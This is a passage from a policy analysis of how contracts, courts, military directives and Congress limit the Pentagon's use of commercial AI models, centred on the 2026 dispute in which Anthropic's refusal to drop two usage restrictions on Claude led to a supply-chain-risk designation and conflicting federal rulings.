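The Pentagon would probably object that notice and review give a company a say in operations. Using a reviewer partly addresses this objection, because the supplier would see the reviewer's finding and not the operational plan. Microsoft's experience also suggests that a supplier can decide on individual requests during a war. In the weeks after October 7, 2023, it gave Israel emergency help with finding hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. But this was a small, temporary arrangement that Israel had reason to welcome. A commander who needed a target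 list within the hour would find such a process much harder to accept.

Speed would remain a problem even with all four rights. The unit moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days, and on a network with eight suppliers an officer could switch to another company's model in minutes. If each supplier had its own reviewer, none would see the whole pattern. A single reviewer for every model on the network could track the use from one supplier to the next, but the Pentagon would have to agree to that in every contract.

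## What happens when a supplier refuses

A supplier that expects a forbidden use can refuse the buyer's terms before signing them. Anthropic did this in February 2026, and the Pentagon responded by barring the company's products from its systems. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether that was legal.

### The red lines and the ultimatum

In fall 2025, officials discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged arguments and draft contract wording by email from December 4 until March 4.

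Amodei defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he worried that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

Two incidents during the talks made officials more suspicious. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross a red line. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, and the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding,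 and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Michael still cited it as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length.

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that would let the government compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The Pentagon would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in the first case and as essential to it in the second. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing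 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

### Exclusion, with a six-month delay

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a government finding that excludes a supplier's product from specified systems and contracts. Hegseth also forbade any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

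Michael wrote the four-page justification afterward, on March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3 under two statutes. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Civilian agencies acted within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, State Department staff were told to "cancel everything", and the Energy Department's nuclear security arm issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its nonmilitary work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026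 revenue.

The military itself kept using Claude. Hegseth had told Anthropic to continue supplying it for up to six months, and according to press accounts the military was using it for targeting in the Iran campaign. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that officials confirmed the use of "advanced AI tools" in that war. Anthropic told the appeals court that it made no sense to demand the product for six months while forbidding contractors to use it. The government can reply that an army cannot drop a tool overnight, even one it distrusts. That reply explains the phase-out but is harder to reconcile with the National Security Agency's reported adoption in April of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

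By September 10, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to finish that month, Michael told reporters. The 180-day period had ended at the start of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that Maven had switched "months ago" and that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Michael also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster, but he wrote the case for excluding Anthropic and so has reason to say this. Even with a cooperative supplier and several replacements available, the Pentagon needed slightly more than six months to replace one company's model.

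### Two statutes with different wording

Congress passed the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 to protect the Pentagon's national security systems from tampering. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit can review decisions under it. Anthropic therefore had to file two lawsuits, which it did on March 9. The statutes define a supply-chain risk similarly, but small differences between the definitions largely account for the different results.

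| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
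| Result | Designation struck down | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Under section 3252, the Pentagon had to show a risk that an adversary would sabotage or subvert its systems. Lin read those words as referring to covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government argued that the company's hostile public statements, together with the executive's question about the operation, raised a risk that it would commit sabotage. Lin found nothing in the record to support that inference.

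The Pentagon had also skipped steps. The statute requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and to tell Congress which ones the department considered. Hegseth asserted that none were reasonably available without discussing any alternatives, and the letters to Congress did not discuss any either. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract in dispute.

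The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. The government no longer disputed that Anthropic lacks access to deployed models. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it.

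The government's remaining argument was that a future version of Claude might contain hidden changes. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reported that at a hearing on July 30, the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware. This fairly describes the difficulty of testing AI, but it applies to every supplier's model. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other models, so the only difference was the government's distrust of Anthropic.

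Lin traced much of that distrust to Anthropic's public criticism and held that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to object beforehand. The government did not defend Hegseth's order to contractors and conceded that no statute supported it.

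Lin's order left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. The government could have declined to renew Anthropic's contract or ended it early, and Lin objected to the punishment that went beyond that.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can be a risk under section 4713 without any bad motive. They relied on the ordinary meanings of "manipulate" ("to skillfully arrange, operate, or control") and "deny" ("to decline to grant or allow"), according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The test therefore "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade group, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

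Under these definitions, the majority could accept that Anthropic had "noble intentions" and still find a risk. Anthropic shapes how Claude works by training restrictions into it, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic pointed out that it has no kill switch. The judges answered that the company shapes every new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

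The majority also accepted a full ban over a narrower measure. Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, had argued in May that the Pentagon could simply stop buying from the company. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, replied that the department had needed to act quickly and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The judges wrote that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every use of Claude by every major contractor. This has some practical force, because ending Anthropic's own contract would not by itself have removed Claude from Palantir's systems.

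Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H.W. Bush appointee, dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the verbs before it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the statute covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". At the May argument, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She wrote that the majority's reading makes a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon dislikes a certain manipulator, not just a possible one. The next supplier would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated" a threat.

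The majority's dictionary reading of "manipulate" covers far too much. A company that updates its software arranges how the product works, and a license that forbids anything declines to allow something. The definition then fits almost every software supplier, and only the secretary's restraint and the courts' review protect them. The text gives the majority some support, because Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not need it. But "otherwise" ties "manipulate" to the items before it, and all of them describe what a spy or saboteur might do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

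The two courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic's speech led the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk. The majority noted that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a $200 million agreement during the years the company was advocating limits on AI, and made the designation only after the company rejected a contract term. The judges concluded that the rejection was the cause. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion.

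The timeline shows that advocacy in general did not provoke the Pentagon, but it cannot separate the effect of the refusal from that of the public criticism, because Amodei published both in one statement on February 26. In his memo, Michael listed four causes of the growing risk, in this order: Anthropic's terms, its alleged demand for a role in approving operations, its conduct in the press, and its question about the operation. Both courts can therefore find support in the memo. Lin required the government to show that it would have done the same without the criticism. She was also judging Hegseth's order to contractors and the presidential order, which are harder to explain as ordinary contracting decisions.

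The government's filings complicate the majority's account. In California, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. Lin inferred that signing the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company. Signing should have been enough if the company's refusal was the only problem.

### What remains in force

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252 but held that they did not govern the 2018 law. Both rulings therefore stand. The section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order to contractors have no effect, and Lin granted a permanent injunction against the agencies that had carried out the president's order. Those agencies may buy Claude again. The Pentagon's exclusion under section 4713 continues, and it also bars contractors from building Claude into Pentagon information systems. A defense contractor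 can presumably still use Claude for unrelated work.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It claims the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panel rulings for the executive branch.

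When Lin ruled, Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that observers expected the government to appeal. The government's earlier appeal, against the preliminary injunction Lin issued in March, had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit decided.

### The June 2026 memorandum

While both cases were pending, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which sets AI policy for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The text, dated June 5, is in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Three of its provisions affect suppliers.

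The first concerns dependence on one company. Officials had 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". This matches Michael's view that relying on one model was a mistake, and is probably the least disputed part of the memorandum.

The second concerns control after delivery. Officials must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block the use of a system that personnel depend on for their missions, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's "knowledge and approval". The approval phrase directly follows "materially modify" and seems grammatically to qualify only that. On that reading, a company may update a model with permission but may not hold any power to stop its use. If the phrase qualifies all three items, a company could keep a power to stop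 the system's use that the government had agreed to.

The narrower reading creates a problem for OpenAI, which claims full discretion over the filters around its models. A filter that can block a request looks like a capability to prevent use, at least for that request. OpenAI could answer that the system remains available for everything else and that the Pentagon knew about the filters when it signed the agreement. Claude Gov already comes close to satisfying the provision, since Anthropic loses control of it on delivery.

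The third provision requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors, so it would apply to the supplier of a model inside an integrator's system. Trump did not define the pattern. A single refusal to sign probably wouldn't qualify, but refusing at each renewal might. Officials may also end a contract "for default", which treats the supplier as having failed to perform.

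An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing or urgent operations, and must report each one to two White House advisers. An exception would let an agency keep a product it needs from a company it is otherwise dropping. Suppliers cannot sue to enforce NSPM-11 because it creates no rights against the government. Trump also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

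### The more a limit works, the riskier it looks

Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a supplier that can enforce a limit resembles the risk the statute covers.

| Form of limit | Can it stop a forbidden use? | How it looks under the majority's reading and NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | No | Denies the buyer nothing by itself |
| Contract ban without technical control | Only if the buyer complies or a dispute succeeds | Leaves the model running, but refusing to drop the ban led to Anthropic's exclusion |
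| Trained refusal | Yes, if the model recognizes the use | Controls how the product works and declines a request |
| Filter the supplier runs | Yes, if it recognizes the use | Same, and the supplier can change it after delivery |
| Power to suspend service | Yes, once the supplier knows | Closest to the capability that NSPM-11 forbids |

The Pentagon can still accept a limit, as it says it has with OpenAI's red lines, and it must make a formal finding before excluding a supplier. But an accepted limit matters most when the Pentagon changes its mind. If the secretary can then threaten to designate the supplier, the limit lasts only as long as the secretary tolerates it. Trade associations told Lin that their member companies feared similar treatment.

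The government replies that people can die if a supplier is able to stop a system. Michael's memo described a company that disables its technology, or changes how a model behaves, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". An officer whose software fails during a strike or an evacuation can't wait for a court to decide who breached the contract. An early Lawfare analysis found serious legal problems with the designation but acknowledged that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues".

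The worry has some basis, since a single executive, Musk, refused to extend Starlink's coverage for a Ukrainian attack. But the memo's description did not fit Claude Gov. After the government dropped that claim, the remaining concern was that new versions might have refusals built in, which the Pentagon can test for before it approves them.

### Contract designs that might meet both concerns

A contract could protect the Pentagon against a sudden shutdown without permitting every lawful use. One test of possible terms is a case where the contract bans using the system to rank targets, but a strike staff starts doing so during a war. The Pentagon needs the system to keep running, while the supplier needs the ranking to stop.

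The simplest term requires the supplier to give notice before ending service, say 180 days, which is about how long the Pentagon took to replace Claude. This fully protects the operation, but the ranking continues throughout the notice period. The strikes on Iran lasted 38 days, so a campaign of that length could end long before the service did. The notice period could be shorter on a network where another supplier's model is already installed and tested, but even 30 days would cover most of such a campaign. Notice lets a supplier leave with less harm to the buyer, but it does little to stop a particular use.

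A narrow suspension takes effect faster. The supplier could block ranking at once and leave translation, logistics and everything else running, much as Microsoft disabled some of Israel's subscriptions and kept others. The military would object to losing a function while using it. The parties could exempt operations already under way, but they would then have to define an operation, and a commander could describe an entire war as one.

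A third design puts the limit into the model before delivery. The supplier tells the Pentagon which requests the model will refuse, officials test it, and neither side changes that version without the other's agreement. Nobody at the company makes decisions during a battle, and no refusal should come as a surprise. This fits NSPM-11's concern with unapproved changes, though a strict reader might still call a trained refusal a capability to prevent use. The design works for a ban on ranking targets, which a model can often recognize from the request. It works less well for a ban on strikes that no person has approved, because the approval happens outside the model. Each new version would also reopen negotiations. A supplier could promise to keep the old version available for a fixed period so that neither side has to rush.

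Emergencies need separate treatment. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, Anthropic offered exceptions by telephone, which a commander under fire could hardly use. The contract could let a senior officer override a ban without asking anyone. The system would record the override, and an independent reviewer with a security clearance would check it within days. After a set number of unjustified overrides, the supplier could begin the notice period. This would not prevent the first forbidden ranking, but someone outside the command would see every one. The danger is that overrides nobody challenges would soon become routine.

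The supplier could also promise not to add red lines during the contract's term. This would address Swingle's worry about new ones, and the company would give up little.

Parts of these designs already existed or had been offered in February. Anthropic could not shut down Claude Gov, had offered to help with a transition, and said it had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". The Pentagon still insisted on all lawful uses, and Hegseth's post accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military decisions. A notice period does not answer that complaint, because Hegseth objected to any private limit on lawful operations, even one that could never interrupt them. Michael's March 4 email nonetheless suggests that a compromise was close. The attached draft would show which limits, if any, the Pentagon was prepared to sign.

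## Limits set by law, military directive and Congress

A contract limit binds one buyer and one supplier, and either can press the other to drop it. Statutes and military directives apply to the Pentagon whichever company's model it uses, and they don't depend on a supplier to defend them. An assessor should still ask who can change each one, who checks that the military obeys it, and how soon outsiders would learn of a breach.

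### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department last revised it in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that can select and engage targets on their own once activated. It requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

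The phrase doesn't require a person to approve each shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the research group LawAI, quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads it as "broader human involvement" in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. On this reading, a person has to assess the area and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

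The directive's main check is senior review. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it. Before the military uses it in operations, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must approve it. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review for "urgent military need". A refusal at either stage would stop the weapon before anyone fired it, which a supplier's breach claim can't do. But every reviewer works for the secretary who wants the weapon, and the department doesn't routinely publish their decisions.

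The review also does not cover most uses of general-purpose models. The directive excludes cyber tools and autonomous systems that are not weapons. Weapons that strike only targets an operator has selected are exempt from the senior review, as are some operator-supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Of the four sample uses from the policy comparison, translating intercepts and profiling residents are clearly outside the directive. Ranking targets is normally outside it too, because the software only produces a list, from which an officer picks a target for an ordinary missile. Only in the fourth use, steering an armed drone, does the software control a weapon, and senior officials would review it only if the drone could choose its own targets.

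CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this boundary is out of date and proposes treating the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring much of the Maven Smart System under the directive. The Pentagon would also have to decide which of the platform's frequent updates count as new weapons, and review by three senior officials is slow for software.

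### The overdue revision

In NSPM-11, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5, 2026, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Commentators debated its contents over the summer. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the directive has detailed rules for guided missiles and drones but no specific testing protocols for AI. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions instead of starting over, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

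The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version of the directive by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. The delay matters to contracts as well as weapons programs, because OpenAI's ban on directing autonomous weapons probably depends on what the current directive requires.

The deputy secretary can reissue the directive without Congress's approval. Nobody outside the department has an obvious way to enforce it in court, and the public may learn of a change only when the new text appears.

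### What Congress has required so far

Congress addresses these questions mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending. Basumallik and colleagues describe three provisions on autonomous weapons, each slightly more demanding than the last.

- The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 and to explain the change.
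- The fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that skipped the review under a waiver.
- Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires written notice to the committees within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must be unclassified and must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The Pentagon may add a classified annex.

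All three require the Pentagon to notify Congress without requiring it to ask first. If the deputy secretary had waived the review on the first day of the 38-day Iran campaign, the notice could lawfully have arrived on day 30. The notice is unclassified, but it goes to committees that may or may not release it. Basumallik and colleagues write that the Pentagon need not notify anyone when a waiver outlasts its estimate. They suggest requiring an update in that case, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

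Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act applies more directly to the everyday use of language models. It orders the Pentagon to set up a team to assess its AI models. The team's framework must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The team must finish the framework by June 1, 2027, and the department must assess every "major" system by January 1, 2028.

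The team must also develop a process for submitting, reviewing and approving use cases, and base the level of assessment on the risk of the final use. This is the closest current law comes to a check on scope growth. In the hypothetical transport command, someone would have had to submit "ranking targets" as a new use when the strike staff first wanted a list of enemy depots, and a reviewer could have asked why a logistics tool was doing it. That depends on what the Pentagon counts as a new use. If a reviewer had already approved "decision support" and the list counted as part of it, the list would not come up for review.

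The statute leaves other gaps:

- A system is "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Maven passes easily. A model that a cell of 20 officers uses to build target lists does not, however many strikes the lists lead to.
- Systems used only for research, development, testing or evaluation don't count until the military deploys them for operations. Basumallik and colleagues think the exclusions may cover some of the most powerful and least monitored systems, and it is unclear whether the framework applies to them at all.
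- Congress set no pass mark. The Pentagon writes the test, applies it and decides what to do about a bad result.
- The dates are late. Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their release, so a model that arrived in early 2026 could serve for almost two years before its first required assessment.

The Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of each milestone, which gives members of Congress regular chances to ask about these issues. A weaker companion provision, section 1535, required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee of senior officials by April 1 to write policy on advanced AI, including guardrails that keep humans making the appropriate decisions. As of June 30, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had met that deadline. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027.

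The same law shows that Congress can write a firm prohibition. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using or buying AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, unless the secretary grants a waiver for a purpose such as research or counterterrorism. Officials can apply that rule by checking a company's name, but Congress has written nothing as definite about what the Pentagon may do with an American model.

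### The fiscal 2027 bill

Lawmakers tried to do more in the next National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), for FY2027, partly because of the Anthropic dispute. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) argues that both versions of the bill "reflect lawmakers' efforts to check the Pentagon's policy power".

The bill has moved slowly. The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 to 212, with an unrelated bill on voter eligibility attached, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed on July 14, with 50 of the 60 votes needed. The Senate took up the question again on July 27, as LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records. On October 22, three weeks into the fiscal year, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military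 Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong guardrails in the final text. No final act appears to have emerged by early December, which isn't unusual, since the last five all became law in the second half of that month. But if Congress doesn't finish before its term ends in early January, both versions lapse. For now, they show only what the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee were prepared to vote on.

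The Senate text goes further on weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of it to a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft. Small Wars Journal (2026) credits Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, with the requirement that humans keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. The text would turn the review process in Directive 3000.09 into law, so the deputy secretary could no longer rewrite it alone. It would also add detail that the directive lacks:

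- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it.
- The system must fall back safely to manual control and give its controllers enough data to monitor it.
- It must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon must run a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

These duties would affect the drones that hunt radar vehicles without anyone approving individual strikes. The commander's judgment at launch could still count as "appropriate". But if jamming cut the radio link, nobody could intervene, so the designers would need another way to stop the drones. The department would have to decide whether a timer was enough. The targeting records would also help with a supplier's biggest problem in detecting a breach, because they would show which targets the software chose, but the Pentagon would keep the records.

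The Senate text would categorically ban AI or autonomous technology from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This ban needs little interpretation, but it covers only that decision, so AI could still help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid. For other lethal force, the text would ban uses "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That phrase comes from the directive, and putting it in a statute would make it harder to delete but leave its meaning mostly to the department's lawyers.

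Basumallik and colleagues note that the text doesn't mention the directive's waiver. The Pentagon would probably argue that the waiver is part of the process Congress was writing into law, and a critic would answer that a statute's requirements bind unless the statute itself allows an exception. One sentence in the final wording could settle this. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would test whether systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

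The House version is less detailed on weapons but covers more kinds of software. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify the commanders responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" a use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it would also extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, because members worried about AI-generated target lists. If that extension survives negotiations with the Senate, the ranked list of depots would come under a military rule for the first time. But the Pentagon would write the rule, so an assessor wouldn't know whether ranking needs anyone's approval until the new policy is published.

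Bloomberg Law reports that the Senate bill would bar using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. That wording closely matches the fourth sample use, whether or not the agency bought its data. But the Arms Control Association found the committee's protections less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. The ban's effect would also depend on any exceptions. A ban on profiling "except as authorized by law" would stop very little, because current law authorizes a good deal of it.

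Neither chamber appears to have addressed whether a supplier may restrict lawful uses, the question that started the dispute. The contents list of the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026) includes sections on competition in AI procurement, adding alternative models to the department's generative AI platform, AI agents, and reporting about other transaction agreements. None of the AI section headings mentions suppliers' usage policies or "any lawful use". Competition would, if anything, make a supplier with firm limits easier to replace. A separate section on information relating to supply-chain risk could affect how the Pentagon excludes the next company, depending on what Congress requires the department to disclose.

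### Data the government can buy

Profiling residents from purchased records is the sample use that existing law restricts least. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. The Court called its decision narrow and did not address foreign affairs or national security. The case also involved records that the government had compelled a company to hand over, and agencies have since argued that buying records is different.

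The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving the government their customers' records in most circumstances. It doesn't cover a data broker that collected much the same information from a weather app. An Army intelligence unit that would need legal process to get location records from a carrier can therefore often buy similar data from a broker.

Intelligence agencies have acknowledged buying data about Americans. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in January 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercial data. Its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the American part of its location data. In a letter Wyden released in January 2024, the National Security Agency confirmed that it bought some records of Americans' internet use.

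The small number of searches, five in two and a half years, counts in favor of internal rules. But the agency's own approval procedure kept the number small, and the agency can change that procedure. The main rulebook for defense intelligence is a 2016 Pentagon manual, which the defense secretary and the attorney general approve. It treats information as "publicly available" if the public can subscribe to it or buy it. The manual still requires an authorized intelligence purpose and limits how long staff may keep information about Americans. Those conditions do more to restrain an individual analyst acting out of curiosity than an agency that has decided on a program.

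Models make this gap more important because they remove much of the labor that used to limit profiling. An analyst needed days to turn one person's phone locations, purchases and subscriptions into a profile, so few people were profiled. A model can repeat the task for everyone in the dataset, and its inferences about a person's religion or health may be more sensitive than anything the agency bought. Statutes written to govern the collection of records don't deal well with what software infers from records an agency already holds.

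The House tried to close part of the gap in April 2024, when it voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The bill would have stopped agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. Opponents argued that a ban would handicap only American agencies, because advertisers and foreign governments could still buy the same records. That argument is somewhat persuasive for counterintelligence, where a rival service may be tracking the same phones. It does less to justify profiling residents, since an advertiser can't put anyone on a watch list or deny them a security clearance.

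### What a seller state can inspect

American drone exports suggest how much a seller can learn when it has a legal right to inspect. Under the Arms Export Control Act, foreign buyers may use American weapons only for certain purposes, such as self-defense and internal security, and need US consent to pass them on. Since 1996 the act has also required a monitoring program. The Pentagon checks government-to-government sales through its Golden Sentry program, and the State Department checks commercial sales through Blue Lantern. Buyers agree to inspections as a condition of sale. For the most sensitive weapons, US officials visit storage sites and count items by serial number.

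In 2015 the State Department set extra conditions on sales of armed drones. Buyers had to use them in line with international law and could not use them for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against their own populations. Later policies made sales easier.

A buyer state thus accepts from Washington roughly the kind of control over use that Hegseth called an improper veto when Anthropic asked for it. The comparison isn't exact, because a government, unlike a company, answers to voters for what it exports. But armed forces around the world plan operations with weapons whose use a foreign seller restricts.

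*Nonproliferation* (2012), a drone-export audit by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that differences between the two inspection programs could expose similar drones to different levels of oversight. It recommended that the departments harmonize the programs. Buyers of AI have a similar problem, because the terms that apply depend on how they buy it.

*Yemen* (2022), a later GAO audit, deals more directly with how equipment is used. From fiscal 2015 through 2021, the Pentagon administered at least $54.6 billion in military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose coalition was bombing Yemen. Despite several reports of extensive civilian harm, the Pentagon had not reported any possible unauthorized use of American equipment, and the State Department could not show GAO that it had investigated any. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) found that both departments needed better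 policies for handling misuse of equipment in Central America. The allegations there involved American-supplied vehicles in Guatemala.

These audits mostly concern aircraft, bombs and jeeps, so they provide little evidence about drones, but they show a general weakness of inspection rights. Inspectors can prove that a missile is still in its bunker by checking serial numbers, but they have no comparable way to learn whether last month's strike was lawful. A language model has no physical stockpile to inspect, and nearly everything an inspector would want to know is in the logs. A right to inspect that doesn't include records of use would be even less useful for AI than it is for drones.

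Seller states have leverage after a sale. An air force that flies Reaper drones needs American spare parts and munitions, so the United States can slow its operations by withholding them. Congress cut off arms to Turkey in 1975 after Turkish forces used American weapons in Cyprus. The embargo lasted three years, but Turkish troops stayed on the island.

### The European exclusion

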